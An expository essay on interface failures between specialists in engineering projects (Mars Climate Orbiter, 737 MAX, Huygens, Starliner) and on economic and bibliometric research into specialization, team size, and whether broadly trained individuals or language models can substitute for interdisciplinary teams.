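NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, when the spacecraft reached Mars on too low a path after a nine-month flight. The accident is best known for a mix-up between pounds and newtons. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) calls that mix-up the root cause but also lists eight contributing causes, without which it might not have led to the loss of the spacecraft.

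The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. When they built up too much spin, small thrusters fired while the wheels slowed down, and each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, calculated the size of each push, and navigators at JPL used the results to work out where the orbiter was. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators counted each push at less than a quarter of its true size.

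The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar panel was on one side, so sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft, and the flywheels had to work against it. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter every day to cancel the effect but then decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars but came within about 57, which was 169 kilometers too low. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have left the orbiter only 12 to 17 kilometers too low, and it could probably have survived at any altitude above 80 kilometers. This estimate is crude because the navigators corrected the course several times on the way, but it suggests that it took both the wrong units and the canceled flip to cause the loss.

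There were warnings for months:

- Format errors made the thruster files unusable until April 1999. Within about a week of starting to use them, the navigators could tell that the files understated the pushes.
- They couldn't easily tell by how much. Their radio measurements showed movement toward or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways.
- They discussed the discrepancies by email and didn't file reports in JPL's formal system for tracking problems.
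- During the last week, their estimates of the closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers. An hour before arrival the figure was as low as 110. The team discussed an emergency correction, but nobody had prepared or tested one.

Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the units error came to light two days later. Between them, the two groups evidently had enough expertise to find it. (It is easier, of course, to find an error when a missing spacecraft proves that there is one.)

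Limited expertise was part of the problem, though. In its second report, NASA (2000), the same board concluded that neither team fully understood how controlling the orbiter's orientation affected its navigation, and blamed inexperience as well as poor communication. The navigators had also assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar panels were symmetrical. Someone trained in both fields would have known to ask about the panel, but somebody would still have had to tell them about the canceled flip.

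NASA concluded that neither gap should have mattered. "The problem here was not the error," said Edward Weiler, the head of space science, in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999). He blamed NASA's systems engineering and its checks for failing to detect it. Much evidence supports this view. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the thruster software from end to end. The orbiter's own computer calculated the pushes in the right units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. One navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter while their group ran three missions at once, and managers had accepted large cuts in money and staff.

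On this view, looking for a cleverer individual would be a mistake. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes JPL's Tom Gavin as saying, "It's unfair to rely on any one person."

This seems right about the units, because a routine comparison of the software's output with the written interface would have caught the error, whoever did the comparison. It is less convincing about the flip, because the navigators would not have learned from a software check that the spacecraft's operating plan had changed. The board's remedy for that was a mission systems engineer who would connect the spacecraft, instrument and ground teams during the flight. The project had none, and the people the board interviewed were unsure who the mission manager was. NASA's findings therefore support both better checks and an integrator.

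### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

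Different groups had worked from different assumptions. In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize and counter an unwanted movement within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested such movements in a simulator, but without the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to leave it out of their manuals.

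The FAA also failed to share information internally. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

Scattered project context does not seem to fully explain this case, because some people at Boeing with the right expertise had seen the danger years before the first crash. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS act on false data.

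Boeing also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor feature. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots moving to the MAX needed simulator training. A system that combined knowledge of aerodynamics, pilots and regulation would probably have raised the same question as the engineer, but it could have prevented the crashes only if managers had been willing to act on the answer.

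### A fault that a test caught

The European probe Huygens nearly failed in a similar way to Ariane 5. It traveled to Saturn aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which was to receive data from the probe as it descended to the moon Titan and relay them to Earth. The two would approach each other at up to 5.5 kilometers per second. At that speed, the Doppler effect raises the frequency of a radio signal by about 18 parts in a million.

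The data also arrive faster by the same proportion. At 8,000 bits a second, that is about one extra bit every seven seconds. The Italian company Alenia Spazio had built a receiver that could handle the changed frequency but not the changed timing, so the receiver would have repeatedly lost track of where each measurement began. The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* reports that the company's engineers understood the timing effect early in the design, but that it was later overlooked. The people who knew about it never wrote it into the requirements, and no review before launch recorded a question about it.

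NASA's engineers had decades of experience with Doppler shifts but hadn't seen the receiver's design. Alenia regarded JPL as a competitor and kept the details secret. NASA could probably have seen them by signing a confidentiality agreement, but didn't think it worth the effort. Richard Horttor, a telecommunications engineer at JPL, later said that anyone on the NASA side would have spotted the problem immediately from a diagram of the receiver.

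Of the four cases, this one best supports using one mind, because one side had the expertise, the other had the project context, and a commercial boundary kept them apart. But Horttor was speaking with hindsight, and Alenia's own engineers had once known both facts and lost sight of one. A single mind would need to remember a detail for years, which is hard for an agent that must keep summarizing its earlier work.

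Boris Smeds, an engineer at the European Space Agency (ESA), found the fault with an in-flight test in which a ground station on Earth imitated the probe's signal. Managers had rejected a full test before launch because it meant taking equipment apart and certifying it again. According to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005), the mission committee first rejected Smeds's proposal as unnecessary, then accepted it six months later, after he found that JPL's ground stations already had most of the equipment needed. A simpler test using only a radio tone would have missed the fault. Smeds insisted on simulating the data as well, and in February 2000 the receiver lost some of it.

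The receiver's settings were fixed in its permanent software, so engineers changed Cassini's path. Cassini would pass Titan at 60,000 kilometers rather than 1,200, so that the probe would move mostly across the line between the two craft, which causes much less Doppler shift than moving along it. Huygens landed on January 14, 2005, and sent back pictures.

Smeds didn't need to know what was wrong with the receiver. A realistic test can reveal a dangerous combination that nobody has thought of, as long as someone argues for the test and someone else agrees to pay for it.

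### What checking is worth

Suppose a project has 100 interfaces, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious mismatch. The chance that there are no mismatches is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A project like this will usually have at least one serious mismatch, even though its engineers get 99 interfaces in 100 right. If checks catch nine mismatches in ten, the chance of a mismatch surviving at any one interface falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance that the whole project has none rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

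A single mind could achieve the same improvement without any checks, but only by making a tenth as many mismatches in the first place. The two remedies can also work together:

| Chance of a mismatch at each interface | Share of mismatches that checks catch | Chance that none remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

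The fourth row might describe one mind that checks its own work. It makes only a fifth as many mismatches as the specialists, but it catches only half of them because it tends to repeat its own misunderstandings. It does no better than specialists who make more mismatches but have good independent checks. The best result comes from a mind that makes few mismatches and has someone else check for them.

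Both remedies matter more in larger projects. With 1,000 interfaces and a 1 percent chance of a mismatch in each, specialists would almost never get them all right. Checks that catch nine in ten mismatches would raise their chance to only 37 percent. To reach 90 percent, they would need a second, independent round of equally good checks.

These percentages are invented, and real mismatches are rarely independent. A programmer who uses pounds in one file may well use them in others. Separate checks can also miss the same problem, as when Ariane's reviewers accepted both the software and a test plan that could not expose the software's limits.

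Boeing's Starliner capsule shows how much depends on the quality of checking. On its first flight, an uncrewed test in December 2019, the capsule copied the time from its rocket before the rocket had set the correct time. As a result, it failed to carry out the right maneuvers after separation and could not reach the International Space Station. This interface error led engineers to look for others while the capsule was still in orbit. According to NASA, they found and corrected a second software error before it could disrupt the separation of the crew and service modules.

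Reviewers eventually made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation (Via Satellite, 2020). NASA also planned to go through the interface documents to establish the authoritative data source for each one.

Starliner's first flight with a crew, in June 2024, also had serious problems. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it briefly could not maneuver fully. NASA released the investigators' report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to qualify the hardware, and mistakes by leaders. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that the agency's wish for two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. According to The Space Review, he also told staff that the investigations of earlier Starliner flights had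 not reached the root cause or done enough about it.

The engineers were still looking for the technical root cause of the thruster problems when the report came out. A mind with broad expertise might have helped them find it, since it could consider chemistry, heat and software together. It would not have directly affected NASA's reasons for wanting a second company.

### The projects nobody investigates

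Accident reports are a poor guide to how often gaps between specialties cause failures. Investigators study failed projects and rarely look for poor communication in successful ones, so a gap like the undiscussed interfaces in the jet-engine study usually gets into a report only if something breaks. Finding poor communication in 80 percent of failed missions would be strong evidence that it contributes to failure if only 20 percent of successful missions had the same problem, but no evidence if 80 percent did.

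Such gaps are probably common in successful projects too. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a program of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures. Smeds, who had worked on several troubled missions, said almost every mission has some design problem. Investigators also know which two facts to connect, while the engineers had to pick them out of everything else they knew, without knowing there was anything to find.

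The orbiter board compared its findings with those of seven other investigations and studies and counted the themes that recurred. Inadequate reviews, risk management and testing each appeared in six of the eight, communication in five, and systems engineering in only two. The list is less informative than it looks because "communication" covers several different things. For the Lewis satellite it meant telling senior managers about decisions, and for Lockheed Martin it meant passing on lessons and a commitment to success. The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory is closer to the cases above, since someone changed what an operating procedure did without telling ESA or the spacecraft's manufacturer. The count also includes no successful missions for comparison.

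Records of faults found before launch avoid part of this problem, because they don't depend on a disaster. Robyn Lutz of JPL examined 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed to work, and from misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the system. Simple coding slips were a much smaller problem.

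This makes it more likely that the famous accidents reflect a common kind of error rather than freak events. But the errors Lutz studied don't include any that testing missed, and both spacecraft came from one laboratory. Both projects also succeeded, because somebody found the errors in time.

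## The burden of knowledge and the growth of teams, from 1992

Misunderstandings about interfaces, like those behind the Voyager and Galileo software errors, are one drawback of dividing work among specialists. People still divide work this way because a specialist usually does a narrow job better than a generalist. Economists have tried to work out when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and why scientists and inventors work in increasingly large teams.

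### When specializing stops paying

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limits how far people can specialize, since a small town can't keep many kinds of specialist busy. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994), first published in 1992, argues that coordination costs usually set the limit sooner. A large city has many pediatricians with nearly the same skills, so it evidently has enough patients for them to specialize further. Most don't, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. Some do specialize in cancer or liver disease, which take far more knowledge to detect and treat.

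In Becker and Murphy's model, a team divides a fixed set of tasks equally among its members. In a team of four, each member does a quarter of the tasks and can spend four times as long on each. Members use part of that time to learn the task and the rest to do it, so output on each task rises more than fourfold. If output rises eightfold, the team produces eight times as much as one person working alone, or twice as much per member.

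A simple formula with this property is 10√n per person. Suppose coordination then costs each person one unit of output for every member of the team. What remains is

10√n − n

An extra member raises the first term by about 5/√n, which shrinks as the team grows. At n = 25 it equals the extra coordination cost of 1, so 25 is the best size, and each person's net output is 50 − 25 = 25. Changing one number at a time moves the best size a long way:

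| Change | Net output per person | Best team size | Output at that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10√n − n | 25 | 25 |
| Coordination costs half as much | 10√n − n/2 | 100 | 50 |
| Everyone has more general knowledge | 20√n − n | 100 | 100 |
| Specializing helps less | 10n^0.2 − n | about 2 | about 9.5 |

The third row gives Becker and Murphy's main explanation for the growth of specialization. They assume that general knowledge makes it more worthwhile to learn a particular task well, so people specialize more as science advances. At most 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote.

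In the last row, two people barely do better than one person alone, who produces 9. People respond to the cost of learning in roughly this way. Becker and Murphy point out that more people take joint degrees in law and economics than in medicine and economics, because a law degree takes much less investment than a medical one.

A language model has already studied every field, so it should gain less than a person does from specializing in one. But its copies can exchange messages quickly, which makes it easier to divide work among them. The economic model doesn't show which effect would be larger. Its coordination costs also include shirking and holding out for a larger share of the proceeds, and a wider education wouldn't prevent either.

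### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, examines how the growth of knowledge affects the people who have to learn it. He starts from the fact that parents can leave their children a factory but not an education. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered, and there is more to learn each time. Future inventors can study for longer, or they can study a smaller part of what is known and rely on partners for the rest.

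Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. The project fell behind until Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person able to do this, joined them.

The model works like this:

1. All knowledge lies around a circle. A future inventor picks a place on it and a breadth b, the share of the circle to learn.
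2. The amount to learn is b × D, where D is the depth of knowledge. Learning more costs more, but broader inventors are more productive because they have more facts and methods to combine.
3. Each idea needs expertise over some share k of the circle. An inventor whose breadth covers k works alone. Otherwise the idea takes k/b people, rounded up. An idea that needs 30 percent of the circle takes two people who know 15 percent each, or three who know 10 percent each.
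4. As the economy grows, inventions become more valuable and each generation studies more. People still become narrower if knowledge deepens faster than their studies expand. If depth rises by 50 percent and people learn 20 percent more, their breadth falls to 1.2/1.5, or 80 percent of what it was.

Jones assumes that forming a team takes no resources, so coordination doesn't affect the result. Specialization still slows progress in the model because people with narrower expertise have less knowledge to build new ideas from. A mind that knew the whole circle of knowledge would never need a partner's expertise and could have ideas that combine any two fields.

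Jones thought the burden might ease if a scientific revolution simplified what people have to learn, or if better teaching helped them learn it faster, though human physiology probably limits how much faster. Language models avoid the burden in a different way, because developers pay to train a model once and can then copy it. Its knowledge can be passed on like a factory, without the repeated learning that education requires.

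### What happened to inventors

Jones tested the theory on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three trends:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25. It rose in all 36 fields of technology.
- Inventors applied for their first patent later in life, by about two-thirds of a year per decade. Jones found birth dates on a public website and, for this trend, counted people who first appeared in the records after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35.
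- Inventors who worked alone changed fields less often between one patent and the next. The chance of a change averaged 54 percent and fell by about 6 percent of its value per decade.

Across fields, the model predicts that inventors in deeper fields will be more specialized but will not have studied for longer, because people move between fields until none pays better than another. In 30 of the 36 fields, the average age at first patent was indeed about 29, while average team size ranged from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Teams were also larger for patents that built on more earlier patents, counted through chains of citations.

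The age trend matters because people who specialize more should need less education if the amount to learn stays the same. Inventors seem to have become more specialized and started later, as one would expect if there was more to learn. But the age data are the weakest part of the evidence. Jones could look up birth dates only for inventors who gave a zip code, and these inventors had not yet assigned their patent to an employer when it was granted. Age at first patent is also a rough measure of education, since people can start late for other reasons.

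In the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title, Jones (2009) also offered the theory as an explanation for why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century, even though the number of people doing research increased enormously.

Teams would also grow if ideas came to need wider knowledge (a higher k), even if inventors stayed as broad as before. Franz, in *Big Ideas or Specialization*, looked for this by measuring the distance between each patent's field and the fields of the patents it cited. For example, a fertilizer patent that cites a telecommunications patent combines distant fields. In preliminary results for 1975 to 1995, the distances grew as fast for people working alone as for teams, though they remained shorter for those working alone. If knowledge had forced inventors to become narrower, one would expect those without partners to combine closer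 fields over time.

This is a fair objection to the claim that specialization is the whole explanation, but it doesn't refute the claim. An inventor can stay in one field and still borrow from others, and patent examiners add many of the citations. As teams become more common, the people who still work alone may be those with unusually broad knowledge.

### More authors, more citations

Teams have grown in science as well as in invention. In 2007 Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, and the share of social science papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 to 51.5 percent. The arts and humanities were the only fields in which single authors still wrote more than 90 percent of papers.

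Teams have kept growing since. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the average number of authors per paper across its combined fields rose from four in 1991 to about eight in 2024. The median also rose, from three to five, so the growth is not due only to a few very large teams. In computer science the average doubled from two in 2000 to four in 2023, according to *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024).

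Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi also found that researchers cite team papers more often than single-author papers, and that the gap is widening. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By the end of the period, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Self-citation explained only a small part of the difference.

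These figures don't show that a team makes better use of its members' time. The average team had more than three members and received about twice as many citations as one person, so it received fewer citations per author. Nobody knows how many hours went into each paper, and most scientists work on several at once. Promising projects may also attract more collaborators and money, so the size of a team may partly result from the quality of the idea.

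### Other reasons for larger teams

Expensive equipment is another possible reason for larger teams, since hundreds of physicists may have to share one particle accelerator. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found more than 20 authors on 3.8 percent of recent papers in physics and astronomy, compared with about 1 percent across the six fields it covered. But equipment can't explain much of the change in mathematics, where teams' share of papers rose from 19 percent at the start of Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi's data to 57 percent at the end. Grants can also enlarge teams by paying for students and assistants, who then become authors, but teams grew even in fields that depend little on grants, so funding is unlikely to be the main cause everywhere.

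Authorship customs are harder to rule out. A colleague whom researchers would once have thanked in a footnote may now appear as an author, and some authors contribute nothing. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* found no obvious reason for the growth in computer science and questioned whether everyone listed had earned authorship. In astronomy, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), the number of papers published per author fell from more than two a year in the nineteenth century to 0.3 in 2025. Longer author lists would produce this decline even if people did the same work as before, but so would an increase in the difficulty of writing each paper.

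Customs have less influence on patents, because the law restricts who counts as an inventor. Customs also can't explain why inventors start later or change fields less often.

Cheaper communication is a stronger rival explanation because it can account for both larger teams and narrower specialists. In the example above, halving the cost of coordination quadruples the best team size, even if the amount to learn stays the same. Email and cheap flights arrived while knowledge was growing, so it is hard to separate the two causes using trends over time.

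### The opening of Soviet mathematics

The end of the Cold War did separate them to some extent. Soviet mathematicians led the world in certain subfields, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication, and few outsiders read Russian. Around 1990 much of their work became available abroad. Mathematicians elsewhere who worked in those subfields suddenly had more to learn. They needed no new equipment, and communication presumably became easier for all mathematicians alike.

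Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the three subfields where Soviets wrote the largest share of papers, including Fourier analysis, with the three where they wrote the smallest. The comparison left out every paper with a Soviet author.

| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
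| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Soviet share | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Smallest Soviet share | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew 33 percent in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong and 23 percent in the other group, a relative difference of about 8 percent (1.33/1.23 ≈ 1.08). A regression that allowed for differences between years and subfields gave the same figure. Agrawal and colleagues estimate very roughly that new knowledge accounted for a quarter of the 33 percent growth.

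Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also began to cite more Soviet work and to publish on fewer topics. Topics per author fell 7 percent more than in the other group, but only 1 percent more when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to come from newcomers, as one would expect if people decide as students how broadly to work.

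Soviet mathematicians came to the West along with their papers, which complicates the test. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, and more of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. Mathematicians who feared for their jobs might have collaborated more to spread their risks. Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for journals published in Japan, which has no record of such immigration, and found a similar effect of about 7 percent.

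The evidence has other weak points. The gap between the two groups took about eight years to become statistically significant, which is slow for a sudden shock, although training a new generation takes years. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 subfields by Soviet strength instead of comparing two groups, the effect was no longer significant in the main sample. Mathematicians might have absorbed the same knowledge without larger teams if it had arrived gradually. The test makes it likely that having more to learn leads people to collaborate, but the size of the effect is uncertain even for mathematics.

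### Large teams and new directions

Citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets, whatever the reason. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans used more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects to study whether large and small teams do different kinds of work. To measure "disruption", they assumed that a paper has changed the direction of its field if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on.

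Suppose 100 later papers cite a certain paper or its sources. Thirty cite only the paper, ten cite both the paper and its sources, and sixty cite only the sources. The paper's score is

(30 − 10)/100 = 0.2

A score of 1 means that later papers cite the paper without its sources, and −1 means that they always cite it along with them. Scores fell steadily as teams grew. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people from smaller teams to larger ones, so it doesn't simply reflect which people prefer small teams. But people may save their more unusual ideas for small teams and join large ones when the direction is already settled.

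Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli have since argued that the score depends too much on how many sources authors cite. A later paper with a long reference list is more likely to cite one of the original paper's sources by chance, which lowers the score even if the original work was just as new. After allowing for such effects, they found that team size made very little difference, and that scores rose slightly with size for teams of eight or more. These findings cast doubt on the idea that large teams are much worse at starting something new.

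### Signs of change since language models

If language models lighten the burden of knowledge, people should need fewer partners. The share of papers with one author has started to rise. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, counted submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. Single authors wrote 20.6 percent of them in 2015 and 10.9 percent in 2024. The share then rose to 11.2 percent in 2025 and reached 17.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1 percent in the same quarter of 2025. It rose in all eight of the site's subject areas, so the growth of any one field can't explain it. Alsudais did not try to establish the cause.

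*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) finds, in a database of more than 300 million works, that the long decline in single authorship slowed or reversed in most fields around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and argues that AI is responsible. The change was large in computer science and psychology, where a model can do much of the coding and statistics, but there was almost none in chemistry or physics, where people have to run the instruments. The change also appeared among researchers who had never published alone before.

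The timing is approximate, because most papers published in early 2023 were written before the release. In journals and other outlets that the database covered throughout, the decline slowed sharply but didn't reverse.

The content of the papers is more informative about the burden of knowledge. In Jones's model, people who could suddenly draw on more expertise would take on wider problems. Matsui found that researchers who wrote alone after 2022 stayed close to their earlier subjects, and that their papers covered a 23 percent narrower range than the papers of researchers who wrote with others. The solo researchers seem to be using AI more to replace a coauthor's labor than to enter fields they never studied. However, Matsui compared two groups after 2022, and those who chose to write alone may already have had narrower interests. Coauthors also bring subjects of their own, which would widen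 the other group's range.

People who still work in teams may be specializing more. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) finds that the spread of language models is associated with more specialized roles, mainly in newly formed teams, where each member takes part in fewer of the tasks. Established teams have changed little. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that models may make it easier to coordinate specialized tasks and combine the results, which could explain the change. If so, Becker and Murphy's model would predict more specialization in teams, even as some researchers find that they no longer need a team.

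## Interdisciplinary teams compared with broadly trained individuals, from 1986

As researchers specialize, some discoveries depend on facts from two fields that nobody has studied together. A team can combine those facts by talking, and one person can do it by learning both fields. In the few studies that compare the two, people with broad experience are usually better than teams at producing something new. It is hard to tell whether breadth is the reason, because people who master several fields tend to be unusual in other ways.

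### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers tighten until blood almost stops flowing. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago proposed that fish oil might help. Swanson was an information scientist and not a physician, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out, and based the idea entirely on published articles. *EpiphaNet* describes the reasoning:

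1. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. Articles on diet reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. The two groups did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that followed from combining them. Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". A specialist in Raynaud's could probably have understood the fish oil articles with little extra training, but had no particular reason to read them.

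Physicians at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time patients could stand the cold before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes among those who took it. The oil helped only patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease. In five of the 11 such patients who took it, the cold no longer set off an attack, compared with one of nine who took olive oil.

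Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, took the trial as support for the method, but it provides only weak support. With groups of 11 and nine, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if fish oil did nothing. The physicians also justified the trial by citing fish oil's effect on blood vessels, so they may have reached the idea without Swanson.

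Someone who had read both literatures would still have had to pick the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's out of many others. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked topics by how many intermediate topics they shared with Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. In the program's list for migraine, magnesium, which Swanson later linked to the condition, ranked 166th. Swanson did not search this way, so the rankings don't test Swanson's judgment. They do suggest that a system with access to every article would need good medical judgment to decide which of a thousand possible links deserved a trial.

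### Words, meanings and interests

Swanson could work alone with finished articles, but specialists on a joint project have to understand one another as they work, and they often don't.

Deborah Dougherty studied 18 new products at five large firms and concluded in 1992 that the firms' departments belonged to different "thought worlds". Technical staff cared about what a product could do, sales staff about what particular customers wanted, and manufacturing staff about whether the factory could make it reliably. Each group thought its view was more or less complete, so people had little reason to ask what they were missing.

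Paul Carlile, who observed product development in the car industry, later distinguished three kinds of boundary between specialists. Earlier cases in this history provide an example of each:

| What differs | Example | Would one mind remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words or notation | Software gives thruster data in pounds, and navigators read them as newtons | Mostly, though a number without a unit is still ambiguous |
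| Meanings | A soil report gives a stiffness for a small test plate, and the structural engineer applies it to a whole foundation | Mostly |
| Interests | A cautious soil engineer recommends a larger footing, and the owner pays for the extra concrete | Only in part |

People with the same knowledge can still have conflicting interests. The owner and the soil engineer may agree on how far the ground will settle but disagree about who should bear the risk. Some conflicts, however, come from dividing the work. An engineer responsible for both the soil and the structure would have no second engineer to blame, and so would have less reason to add a margin of safety for self-protection.

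Specialists also have a stake in the methods they spent years learning. *The Toolkits of Creative Teams*, an Association for Psychological Science article on Hollywood animation, notes that experts tend to steer a project toward their own specialty. A team with many experts in one main tool may therefore be less creative, even if it has plenty of other tools available. Someone who knew all the tools equally well would have less to lose by switching.

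In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison described how specialists can work together without learning a second specialty. He compared physics laboratories to "trading zones", where peoples with different languages exchange goods. They can agree on a price without agreeing on what the goods mean, and they often develop a simple shared language for trading. At MIT's radar laboratory during the Second World War, physicists learned to describe microwave equipment as if it were an ordinary electrical circuit. Engineers could then use these descriptions in their calculations without learning the full theory of the electromagnetic fields inside the equipment.

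A trading zone, like an interface, reduces how much each side has to learn. But a shared language takes time to develop and works only for the matters it was made to cover. It can help people bargain over their interests, but it won't make those interests the same.

### Comic books by one creator or several

The nearest thing to a direct test is Alva Taylor and Henrich Greve's 2006 study of comic books, *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* Comics made by a single creator compete in the same market as comics made by teams. Taylor and Greve followed the careers of people behind thousands of comics from 234 publishers, and used collectors' prices to measure each comic's value. They treated each genre a creator had worked in, such as crime, fantasy or comedy, as a separate field of knowledge.

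They looked at the spread of values as well as the average, because an unusual combination can produce a flop as easily as a hit. Teams produced comics with more varied values than individuals did, especially if the members had worked together before. But individuals who had worked in many genres made better use of that experience than teams whose members had it between them.

In *Lateral thinking*, a popular account of the research, Epstein says that a team of three people with one genre each did better than an individual who had worked in two, but that beyond four genres an individual did better than a team with the same range. Other retellings say individuals began to do better at four genres, so it is safer to treat the number as approximate. Epstein also says that the number of genres a creator had worked in mattered more than the publisher's resources, years of experience or the number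 of comics made.

This fits the idea that one person can combine knowledge more easily than several people can by talking to each other, but it is weak evidence about engineering. Writing in a genre such as crime doesn't require a professional degree, and one person can finish a whole comic. Creators also lose far less depth by working in five genres than engineers do by trying to learn five branches of engineering.

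Taylor later went further, Kardashian reports in *Different Roads to Innovation* (2011), saying that a company able to choose should prefer one great innovator to a team of good ones, because such a person can have ten times a team's creative output. Teams that had learned to work together came close. Taylor also wanted smart colleagues to question the innovator's ideas, since even Steve Jobs was often wrong. The tenfold figure describes rare individuals and doesn't show what an average person would gain by learning more fields.

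### Broad scientists and inventors

Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, studied 4.1 million papers by 2.3 million scientists. They classed scientists as specialists if at least half of their first-authored papers were in a single field, out of 292, and as generalists otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 55 percent in the 1960s to 40 percent in the 2010s.

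Risha and colleagues then compared interdisciplinary teams of only generalists with teams of only specialists from different fields. They scored each paper on disruption, the citation measure that Wu and colleagues had used to compare large and small teams. As the number of fields in a team rose from three to ten, specialist teams' chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5 to 4.3 percent, while generalist teams' chance hardly changed. After allowing for team size, year and career age, generalist teams had 31 percent higher odds of writing such a paper. Their papers also cited more surprising combinations of journals.

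Both sides of this comparison are teams. Only 2 percent of the generalist teams had members with exactly the same fields, so most of them divided some knowledge among their members. The result therefore favors teams of people who know something about one another's fields, as in the partial mirroring that Colfer and Baldwin recommended.

The measurements are rough. A scientist with only three papers, each in a single field, counts as a generalist only if all three are in different fields. Disruption scores are also still disputed. The title of *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) contradicts Wu and colleagues' finding.

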